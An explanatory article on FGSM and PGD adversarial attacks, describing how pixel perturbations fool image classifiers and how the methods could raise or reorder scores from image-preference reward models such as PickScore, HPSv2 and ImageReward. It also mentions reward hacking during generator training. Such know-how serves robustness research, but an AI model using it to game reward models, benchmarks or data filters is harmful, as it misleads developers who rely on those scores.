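# FGSM and PGD attacks on models that score images by human preference

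## What is a preference scorer, and what would it mean to attack one?

A preference scorer is a model that takes a text prompt and an image and returns a number meant to predict how much people would like that image for that prompt. Most papers call it a reward model. Developers of text-to-image generators use scorers because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Scorers are neural networks, and small, deliberate changes to an image can greatly change a neural network's output. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are standard ways to compute such changes. Researchers devised both for image classifiers, which sort images into fixed categories. A scorer has no categories and takes a prompt as well as an image, so the methods need some adapting.

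Suppose the prompt is "the moon is over the cow", an example from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024). Image A shows a cow in a field with the moon above it, and image B shows the cow floating above the moon. Nearly everyone would pick A. A scorer takes the prompt and one image at a time and returns a number for each pair. The image with the higher number is the one it predicts people will prefer.

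### Three designs

The simplest design is the dual encoder. It descends from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. One network turns the prompt into a vector t, another turns the image into a vector v of the same length, and the score compares the two:

score = T × (t · v)

Both vectors have length one, so t · v is the cosine of the angle between them. T is a scaling factor learned in training. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built PickScore this way in *Pick-a-Pic*. They further trained a large CLIP model on choices from a web app, where a user typed a prompt, got two images and picked one or declared a tie. For HPSv2, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) used a CLIP model of the same architecture but hired labellers to rank the images. Their paper, *Human Preference Score v2*, reports the cosine multiplied by 100.

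The image network in a dual encoder never receives the prompt, so a given picture yields the same v for every prompt. The text network can lose track of word order. Lin and colleagues tested several scorers on Winoground, where each item has two captions made of the same words and two images to match with them. PickScore matched everything correctly on 6.8% of items and HPSv2 on 4.0%, while random guessing gets 16.7%. For the moon and the cow, then, A may lead B by very little or not at all, so an attacker may need to shift the scores only slightly to put B ahead.

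ImageReward brings text and image together earlier. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, started from BLIP, another model trained on pictures and captions. They combined its text and image features through cross-attention, a layer in which the representation of one input draws on the relevant parts of the other, and added a small network on top that outputs a single number. The number has no fixed range and can be negative. (On Winoground this model managed 12.8%, still below chance.)

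Newer fused scorers keep the scoring layer but put it on top of a general vision-language model, the kind that can also chat about a picture. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), the successor to HPSv2, uses Qwen2-VL. Its scoring layer outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve instead of a single score, which allows for disagreement among annotators. Arena, the company behind a public leaderboard where users vote between images, has a larger scorer, described in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). It adds a single linear layer to the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-27B. Its training also varied brightness, contrast and saturation and added pixel noise, to make the score less sensitive to low-level image statistics.

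A multimodal judge is a vision-language model that has no scoring layer. It answers a question about the image, and the answer serves as the score. For VQAScore, Lin and colleagues insert the prompt into a yes-or-no question, such as 'Does this figure show "the moon is over the cow"?', and use the probability that the model answers "Yes". This measures whether the image matches the text, which is only part of what people like about an image, but developers use it alongside preference-trained scorers. *DEPICT* (2026) still includes the same question as one component of its score. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the model two images and uses the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether one is better than the other.

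Other judges give their verdict as text. UnifiedReward, from Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, produces either a rating for one image or a sentence naming the better of two. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, found ratings from one to ten too coarse to separate close candidates. They also put eight images in one message to the judge Qwen3-VL-8B and found that shuffling them, with the images themselves unchanged, changed the top pick in 62.5% of groups. An attack on a judge of this kind has to show an effect beyond what reordering alone causes.

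### Learning from pairs

The data behind most of these scorers consist of comparisons: a prompt, two images, and a record of which one somebody preferred. People find it easier to choose than to grade, but a list of choices contains no target score. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link. It sets the probability that a person prefers A to B for prompt p to the logistic function of the difference in scores:

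P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(p, A) − s(p, B)))

Equal scores give each image a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring image 73%, and a lead of three gives it 95%. The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.31 when the model scored A one point higher and 1.31 when it scored A one point lower. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all comparisons. Xu and colleagues write the loss in this form. PickScore and HPSv2 use a softmax over the two scores, which is equivalent, and PickScore also sets a target of one half for each image in a tie. HPSv3 averages the logistic function over its two bell curves. Among the multimodal judges, UnifiedReward was trained to predict the words of the correct verdict, and VQAScore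 uses no preference data.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of images for the same prompt, so adding ten points to all of them would change nothing. An absolute score therefore means little, and a PickScore of 22 can't be compared directly with an ImageReward of 0.26. The differences that developers care about also tend to be small. On HPSv2's animation prompts, the average score ranges from 23.34 for the weakest generator that Wu and colleagues tested to 28.24 for the strongest, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 differ by 0.22. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), training a generator to raise its PickScore increased the average from 21.70 to 22.82. If two images for the same prompt differed by that much, the model would predict about a 75% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. An attack that adds one point to an image's PickScore therefore raises it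 about as much as that training raised the average.

The loss also doesn't directly limit how fast the score can change as the pixels of one image change. It compares finished images with each other, and most of these are ordinary generator outputs. A scorer can therefore rank its training pairs well while its score still changes very sharply in pixel directions that the pairs never covered.

### What developers do with the scores

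*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, April 2026) describes how scorers are used at almost every stage of text-to-image generation. Developers use them to compare generators, filter training data, pick the best of several outputs, and provide the reward when fine-tuning a generator. What an attacker can gain depends on the use. Benchmarks report average scores, and a difference of tenths of a point can change the ranking. A data filter has a threshold, so an image's score only has to rise enough to pass it. When a developer picks the best of several outputs, only their rank matters.

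Training is the most demanding use of a preference scorer. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method, a generator produces several images for one prompt, and the update makes images like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Chang and colleagues list PickScore and HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2, among the usual rewards. Training itself searches for high scores, without an attacker, and can end in reward hacking, where the score rises but the images do not improve.

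| Scorer | Design | Human judgements behind it | A recent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Dual encoder | 584,000 choices by app users | Reward for the generator FLUX.2-dev (2026) |
| HPSv2, HPSv2.1 | Dual encoder | 798,000 choices by hired labellers | Yardstick for other rewards (2026) |
| ImageReward | Fused, on BLIP | 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators | Optimising a generator's starting noise (2026) |
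| HPSv3 | Fused, on Qwen2-VL | 1.17 million comparisons | Picking the best of several images (2025) |
| Arena reward model | Fused, on Qwen3.6-27B | About 5 million votes | Reward for FLUX.2-dev (2026) |
| VQAScore | Judge, probability of "Yes" | None | Component of DEPICT (2026) |
| UnifiedReward | Judge, written verdict | 236,000 samples, video included | Building preference data (2025) |

GRPO needs only the scores, but some other methods also need the scorer's internals. Xu and colleagues proposed Reward Feedback Learning, which computes how each pixel of a generated image affects the score and uses this information to update the generator's weights. *ReNO* (2024) uses it to update the random noise from which the generator starts, leaving the weights unchanged. A pixel attack requires the same information, but the attacker uses it to change the pixels directly instead of passing it back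 through the generator.

### Gradients, budgets and access

FGSM and PGD both use the gradient of the score with respect to the input image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels is a list of 150,528 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The gradient has one entry for each of these numbers, which gives the rate at which the score would change if that number rose slightly and the others stayed the same. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's weights to change the model, whereas an attack keeps the model and the prompt fixed and changes the image.

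The change is the perturbation, δ, and the scorer receives x + δ in place of the original image x. Without a limit on δ the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could paint a better picture. The limit is the budget, ε, and stating it requires a way to measure size. Two are common:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.

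L-infinity and L2 budgets permit quite different changes. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and if all 150,528 values move that far, the L2 norm is about 12. Switching a single value from fully off to fully on has an L2 norm of only 1, but it is about 32 times the L-infinity budget. Most work on images uses L-infinity, and 8/255 is a common setting. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) uses it in an attack on a CLIP-based scorer and ImageReward, but that attack adds altered images to the scorer's training data so that the model learns the wrong preferences. When used against a finished scorer, FGSM and PGD change the input image and not the model.

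Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and a black-box attack as one with minimal knowledge, perhaps only the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. Someone who has the weights but not the training data is a gray-box attacker, in between the two. Researchers who study adversarial examples usually use "white-box" more loosely, for any attacker who has the weights and can compute gradients, and that is the relevant sense for FGSM and PGD. Anyone can get this access to PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward by downloading the models. To attack a private scorer, the attacker has to estimate gradients from many queries, or compute the perturbation on a public model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the private one. PickScore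 and HPSv2 were built from the same kind of CLIP model, which ought to help perturbations transfer between them.

### What the attacker wants

With the prompt fixed, an attacker has two natural goals. The first is to find a δ within the budget that makes s(p, x + δ) as large as possible. The second is to reverse a ranking by changing B, within the budget, until s(p, B + δ) exceeds s(p, A), or by lowering A's score if A is the image the attacker can change. A reversal only has to close the gap between the two scores, which may be tiny for the moon and the cow.

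A wrong ranking alone does not prove an attack, because scorers often misrank unaltered images too. PickScore earned 70.5% on held-out choices, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing, under a rule that gives half credit for some ties. Some errors are systematic. In 2025, Ba, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP tend to give lower scores to richly detailed images that go beyond the literal prompt, even though people like them. Identifying an adversarial example requires comparing an image with an altered copy of itself and finding that the score changes when a person's opinion would not.

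That last condition is harder to check for a preference scorer than for a classifier. A cat with slightly altered pixels is still a cat, so the label "dog" is wrong. But slight alterations can affect how much people like an image. Brightening every pixel by 8 steps out of 255 stays within the usual limit on pixel changes, and some viewers may well prefer the brighter picture, in which case the scorer was right to raise its score.

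## How do FGSM and PGD work on an image classifier?

Every image in a classifier's test set has a correct label, so the attacker's goal is easier to state than for a preference scorer. The classifier takes an image x and gives each category a probability. Its loss, L(x, y), is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label y. For a picture of a cat, the loss is 0.11 if the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 90%, and it rises to 3.00 if a perturbation cuts that probability to 5%. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that makes L(x + δ, y) as large as possible.

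For a deep network, no formula gives the best δ, and the attacker can't try every candidate. Even if each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image could only go up or down by ε, there would be 2^150,528 combinations. The attacker can use the gradient instead. Backpropagation, the same procedure used in training, computes the gradient for all the pixels at once, with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

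### One step: the fast gradient sign method

In 2013 Szegedy and others found adversarial examples with a general-purpose optimiser, but it was too slow for large-scale use in training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single calculation. They approximated the loss around x by a straight line. With g for the gradient of the loss at x and n for the number of pixel values, the approximation is

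L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker can't change L(x, y), so only the sum matters. An L-infinity budget lets each δᵢ take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others do, which means the attacker can maximise each product separately. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the product is ε times the absolute value of gᵢ. Together these choices make up FGSM:

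δ = ε · sign(g)

predicted gain = ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

The sum of absolute values, ‖g‖₁, is the L1 norm of the gradient.

For an image with three pixel values, a gradient of (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) and ε = 0.03, FGSM sets δ to (0.03, −0.03, 0.03). The predicted gain is 0.03 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.024. The third value moves as far as the second, although its gradient is only a fifth as large, because ε limits only the largest change and the other values can move just as far. A perturbation proportional to the gradient, scaled to the same limit, would be (0.012, −0.03, 0.006), with a predicted gain of 0.018. The sign function is easy to omit when copying the formula. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) prints the formula without it, which describes a different attack.

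Under the linear approximation, no perturbation within the budget can gain more than ε‖g‖₁. The true loss can curve, so the real gain may be larger or smaller. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the same first-order result for other ways of measuring δ. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation points along the gradient, and the predicted gain is ε‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the gradient's ordinary length. The paper notes that curvature could in principle outweigh this estimate for perturbations of practical size, but the linear term dominated in its experiments. The algebra only needs a function with a gradient, so it doesn't depend on what the output means.

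In the three-pixel example, ‖g‖₂ is 0.55. The FGSM perturbation has an L2 length of 0.052. An L2 attacker with a budget of that length would choose about (0.019, −0.047, 0.009), for a predicted gain of 0.028. This gain is larger than FGSM's because the L2 attacker can concentrate the perturbation on the second pixel, changing it by more than the L-infinity limit of 0.03.

For logistic regression, the FGSM perturbation is exactly the one that raises the loss the most for a given ε. The model turns a weighted sum of the pixels into a probability, so the direction that raises the loss doesn't change as the pixels change. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of FGSM images at ε = 0.25.

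### Why changes this small add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions and their inputs have many dimensions. At the time, researchers tended instead to blame the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting.

Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, and the weights have an average size of 0.001. Changing one typical pixel value by 8/255 shifts the output by about 0.00003, which is negligible. If every value moves by 8/255 in the direction that raises the output, the shifts add up to 4.7. In general, the output moves by εmn, where ε is the change to each value, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The L-infinity budget limits how much each value can change but not how many can change, so a larger image gives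 the attacker more values to change without making any single change more visible.

Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less, because about half of its changes push the output the wrong way. If all the weights had a size of 0.001, random changes of plus or minus 8/255 would typically shift the output by about 0.012, almost 400 times less than the aligned changes. A classifier can therefore classify a noisy photograph correctly and still fail on an adversarial one that looks cleaner.

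Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected one part of the argument. The growth εmn is proportional to n only if m stays the same as images get larger. Developers start training with smaller weights when a neuron has more inputs, to keep its output in a reasonable range. The typical weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the total effect grows in proportion to √n. Doubling the height and width of an image gives four times as many values but only about twice the vulnerability. They proved that vulnerability grows this way for a wide class of networks before training, and found in experiments that the pattern persists after training, though strong regularisation weakens it.

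Deep networks are nonlinear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these make training easier. When the researchers moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction, the class scores inside the network changed in long, nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. On this view, adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than rare pockets that an attacker must hit exactly.

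The linear view also offers an explanation of transfer. Models trained on the same task may learn similar weights, and a perturbation raises a second model's loss if it points even roughly along that model's gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by making adversarial examples on a deep network and giving them to two other models. When a simple linear classifier (softmax regression) and the deep network both got an image wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points, the figure was 54.3%. Shared linear behaviour is thus a good explanation for some of the transfer, but not for every mistake.

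The error rates from 2014 were high even though the attack took a single step:

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate on FGSM images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, small colour photos | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A change of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 is large, but MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and people can still read them. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled pixel values, so the two settings are not directly comparable. Training the maxout network on both clean and FGSM examples reduced its MNIST error rate on FGSM examples to 17.9%.

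The standard illustration became a panda photograph that Goodfellow and colleagues used to attack GoogLeNet, a network trained on the photo collection ImageNet. They set ε to 0.007, which matched the smallest step an 8-bit image can store after the network rescaled its input. The network classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, a result reproduced in slides from the University of Idaho's *Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024).

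### Taking the step several times

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and uses its signs to change the pixels by the full budget. If the loss curves along that step, some of the signs will be wrong by the end of it. For this reason, the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva et al., 2018) strongly advise against relying on FGSM.

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and compute a new gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, called this the basic iterative method. (Their main question was whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them, and many did.) They worked with pixel values from 0 to 255 and started from the original image, x₀ = x. Each step was

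xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

Here gₜ is the gradient at the current image xₜ, and α is the step size, which they set to 1. The clip function keeps each value within ε of its original and between 0 and 255. With ε = 8, a pixel that started at 100 can move between 92 and 108, and one that started at 250 can move between 242 and 255.

Kurakin and colleagues set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. This gives 10 steps for ε = 8, 20 for ε = 16, and 36 for ε = 32. A pixel that moves by 1 each time needs ε steps to reach the edge of the budget, so the rule leaves a few to spare. A pixel that reverses once needs two extra steps, one to go back and one to make up the lost ground. They described the rule as a heuristic that gives enough steps to reach the edge while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

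### Projected gradient descent

A year later Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that the basic iterative method was essentially projected gradient descent, a standard way to optimise a function when the solution must stay inside a given region. They added random starting points and restarts. With an L-infinity budget and pixel values from 0 to 1, the attack runs as follows:

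1. **Random start.** Add to each pixel value a random number between −ε and ε, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
2. **Gradient.** Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. **Signed step.** Move each value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. **Projection.** Where a value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to exactly ε away.
5. **Clipping.** Set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
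6. **Repetition.** Go back to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.
7. **Restart.** Run the whole procedure again from a new random start, as often as the computing budget allows, and keep the image with the highest loss.

PGD with no random start, a single step and α = ε is FGSM. With no random start but several steps, it is the basic iterative method. The random start also makes restarts worthwhile, since for a deterministic model every run from the same point would end at the same image.

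Projection replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget the region is a box, so the attacker can project each pixel value separately. Suppose a value was originally 0.50, ε is 0.03 and the value is now 0.52. A step of 0.02 takes it to 0.54, and projection returns it to 0.53. The value stays there if the next gradient still points upward, but it can move back if the gradient points downward, which cannot happen in FGSM.

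Steps 4 and 5 enforce different limits. A pixel that started at 0.99 could reach 1.02 under the budget alone, which is not a valid pixel value. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, stress that the allowed region is the overlap of the budget and the range of valid pixels. In the L-infinity case this overlap is a smaller box, so the order of the two steps doesn't matter. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that either order gives the exact projection.

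One reason to use only the sign of the gradient and ignore its size is that the raw gradient at an unaltered image is usually too small for efficient progress, as Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) explain in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. When the classifier is confident and correct, the loss is close to zero and nearly flat, so a step proportional to the gradient would hardly move the image. A signed step still moves each pixel by α unless the gradient for that pixel is exactly zero. Mądry and colleagues give a more practical reason, that signed steps make the step size easier to choose. By the argument behind FGSM, a signed step also increases a linear approximation of the loss as much as any single step can when no pixel may move by more than α.

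### Choosing the steps

The attacker has to choose α and the number of steps together. The settings below come from Kurakin, Mądry, Maini and their colleagues, and from the defaults of the Torchattacks software library. All budgets and step sizes assume pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Images | Budget | ε | Step size α | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative, 2016 | ImageNet | L-infinity | 8/255 | 1/255 | 10 |
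| PGD, 2017 | MNIST | L-infinity | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 or 100 |
| PGD, 2017 | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 in training, 20 in the hardest test |
| PGD, library default | Any | L-infinity | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 |
| PGD, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50 in training, 500 in tests |
| PGD, library default | Any | L2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10 |

A random start can put a pixel at the wrong edge of its range, 2ε from where it should end up, which is 16/255 when ε = 8/255. Seven steps of 2/255 cover only 14/255, so a few pixels could never cross the full range in the short CIFAR-10 runs, while ten steps are enough. More steps help until the loss stops rising, but each one needs another forward and backward pass. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used up to 100 steps with 20 restarts, or 2,000 gradients per image, compared with one for FGSM. Even 100 steps may be too few for a hard target. According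 to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), strong attacks may need thousands of steps to measure a model's robustness accurately.

With a fixed step size, the image can also jump back and forth when it is near a peak in the loss, so the last image may have a lower loss than an earlier one. Croce and Hein's version of PGD, built for a third kind of budget based on the L1 norm, stores the best image so far and adjusts the step size as it goes.

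### The L2 version

For an L2 budget three of the steps change. The random start comes from inside a ball of radius ε around the image. The step follows the gradient, rescaled to length α:

step = α · g / ‖g‖₂

For the gradient (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) and α = 0.1, the step is about (0.037, −0.091, 0.018), so the pixel values now move in proportion to how much they matter. Projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it has become too long and otherwise leaves it alone:

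δ → δ · ε / max(ε, ‖δ‖₂)

A perturbation of length 0.8 under a budget of 0.5, for instance, keeps its direction while every entry shrinks to 62.5% of its size.

Projecting and then clipping always gives a legal image here, because clipping never moves a pixel further from its original value, but it may not give the nearest legal image. Suppose two pixels start at 1.0 and 0.5, the budget is 0.25, and the perturbation has reached (0.3, 0.4). Projection shrinks it to (0.15, 0.2), and clipping then changes it to (0, 0.2) because the first pixel is already at its maximum. However, (0, 0.25) is also legal and is closer to (0.3, 0.4). Clipping first would have given the nearest legal image in this example, but neither order is exact in general. Croce and Hein found that projecting and then clipping noticeably weakens attacks with an L1 budget.

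The same L2 budget also allows less change per value on a large image than on a small one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a budget of 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each by about 2.3 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. On a 224 by 224 image the same budget allows only a third of a step per value. To keep the average change per value the same, ε has to grow with the square root of the number of values, to about 3.5.

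### Why "descent", and which sign to use

The name "projected gradient descent" is confusing because the attack raises the loss L, while gradient descent minimises a function by stepping against its gradient. Raising L is the same as lowering −L, so Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as projected gradient descent on the negative loss. Stepping against the gradient of −L means stepping along the gradient of L, which explains the plus sign in the update.

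That plus sign belongs to the untargeted attack, which raises the loss for the correct label and accepts any wrong answer. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong answer. It uses the loss for the label the attacker wants and steps downhill on it:

- Untargeted: xₜ + α · sign(gradient of L(xₜ, correct label))
- Targeted: xₜ − α · sign(gradient of L(xₜ, desired label))

Targeted and untargeted attacks use the same projection and clipping. Kurakin and colleagues used the targeted form because ImageNet has many similar categories, and an untargeted attack may do no more than make the network confuse two breeds of sled dog. They targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability for the original image, which produced mistakes such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane.

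With only two classes, untargeted and targeted attacks are identical, since any probability that one label loses goes to the other. With more classes they can differ, because the quickest way to make "cat" less likely may be to make "lynx" more likely, which doesn't help an attacker who wants "dog". Switching from an untargeted to a targeted attack requires changing both the label, from the correct one to the target, and the sign of the step, from plus to minus. Flipping only the sign makes the classifier more confident in the correct label, and changing only the label pushes the image away from the target.

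## What do many steps find that one step misses?

Curvature can make FGSM's single step fail, even for a score with one input. Suppose the score is u − u², the starting point is u = 0, and the budget lets u move by at most 1. The slope is 1 − 2u, which equals 1 at the start, so the linear approximation predicts that a full step will gain 1. FGSM moves to u = 1, where the score is 0 again, and gains nothing. An attacker who takes steps of 0.25 computes the slope again at u = 0.25, where it is still positive, and moves on to u = 0.5. The slope there is zero, so the attack stops with a gain of 0.25, the largest possible.

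In that example the direction was right but the step was too long. With two or more pixels the direction can also be wrong, because changing one pixel can alter the effect of changing another. Take the score u + v − 3uv, where u and v both start at 0 and can move by up to 1 in either direction. Both slopes are 1 at the start, so FGSM moves to (1, 1), which lowers the score from 0 to −1. The best score is 3, at (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and reaching it requires moving one pixel against its initial gradient. Mądry and colleagues observed the same thing in trained networks, where some adversarial perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. The linear approximation would have predicted that these perturbations lower the loss.

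A larger budget doesn't solve the problem. When Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, it cut the accuracy of the Inception v3 network by about half at ε = 2 (out of 255), and accuracy stayed at about that level up to ε = 32. The basic iterative method did more damage at every budget below 48, and its images did not always lie at the edge of the budget, just as the best u was 0.5 and not 1.

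### Step size, steps and restarts

Several steps can overshoot too. On u − u², steps of 0.4 take u from 0 to 0.4, then to 0.8, then back to 0.4, and the cycle repeats. The score alternates between 0.24 and 0.16, so the result depends on whether the attacker stops after an odd or even number of steps. Very small steps avoid this but may not get far enough. Ten steps of 0.01 only reach u = 0.1, for a score of 0.09.

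Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, trace the overshooting to the sign function. In ordinary gradient ascent, the steps shrink as the slope flattens near a peak. A signed step of size α equals a gradient step with step size α/|g|, which grows as the gradient g shrinks, so the pixel still moves by α near the peak and passes it.

For tests with 100 steps, Mądry and colleagues set the step size α to 2.5ε/100. The steps then add up to 2.5ε, which is enough to cross the allowed region and still move along its edge.

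Restarts help when the outcome depends on where the attack begins. On u + v − 3uv, PGD from (0, 0) with steps of 0.25 always changes both pixels by the same amount. It ends up alternating between (0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and its best score is 0.31. From a random start at (0.2, −0.1), the two pixels soon move in opposite directions, and the attack reaches the maximum score of 3 at (1, −1) in six steps.

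In the real networks that Mądry and colleagues tested, however, the starting point had little effect on the final loss. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps. The runs ended at images about as far apart as randomly chosen points in the allowed region, yet their final losses were close together, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist, but 100,000 restarts had not found one.

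Extra steps and restarts still matter for images that an attack only just fails to change. The next table shows the accuracy of two networks under increasingly long attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained both networks on PGD examples to make them more robust. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so an attack needs as many of each as the number of steps multiplied by the number of runs.

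| Network | Attack | Forward and backward passes per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 800 | 90.4% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
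| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

On MNIST, the error rate is 4.4% under FGSM and 10.7% under the longest attack. Most of the difference appears within the first 100 passes, and the next 1,900 add only 2.5 points.

The starting point can matter more on large models. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) introduces SPARK, which supplies a starting perturbation in place of a random one. Across six recent vision-language models, SPARK raised the average success rate of one existing attack from 50.5% to 65.8%, and of a stronger attack from 61.6% to 69.0%.

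### Letting the attack set its own step size

With a fixed step size, a tester who picks a bad value may conclude that a model is robust when it isn't. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed Auto-PGD, which leaves only the number of steps to choose. It begins with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check it halves the step size if either of these holds:

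- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the best loss has not improved since.

Each time the attack halves the step size, it returns to the best image so far. The early large steps explore the region, and the later small steps improve on the best image found. Each update also adds a quarter of the previous movement, a form of momentum.

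Without momentum, the u − u² example shows how halving the step size helps. Steps of 2 send u back and forth between 1 and −1, the two ends of its range. After the first halving, steps of 1 send it back and forth between 0 and 1. After the second, a single step of 0.5 lands on the peak.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 networks, giving every attack the same number of steps. When all the attacks used the standard loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The average improvement was small, and Auto-PGD's main advantage is that it needs no tuning. Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the version of PGD that most often beat the other five.

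The researchers also combined two variants of Auto-PGD with two other attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that had proposed robust models. Accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 points lower for 13 models. Many of the original tests had relied on PGD, so taking many steps does not by itself make a test reliable.

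### Networks that resist FGSM and fail under PGD

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained three versions of the same network on CIFAR-10, one on ordinary images, one on FGSM examples and one on PGD examples. They tested each version on clean images and under both attacks, with ε = 8/255.

| Trained on | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
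| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples appears almost immune to FGSM, but PGD fools it on every image. It is even more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, although the perturbation is meant to make the task harder. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation and always produces the same narrow kind of pattern, so the network can learn to infer the label from the pattern. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 8 points compared with ordinary training, but it was the only one of the three training methods that gave real protection against PGD.

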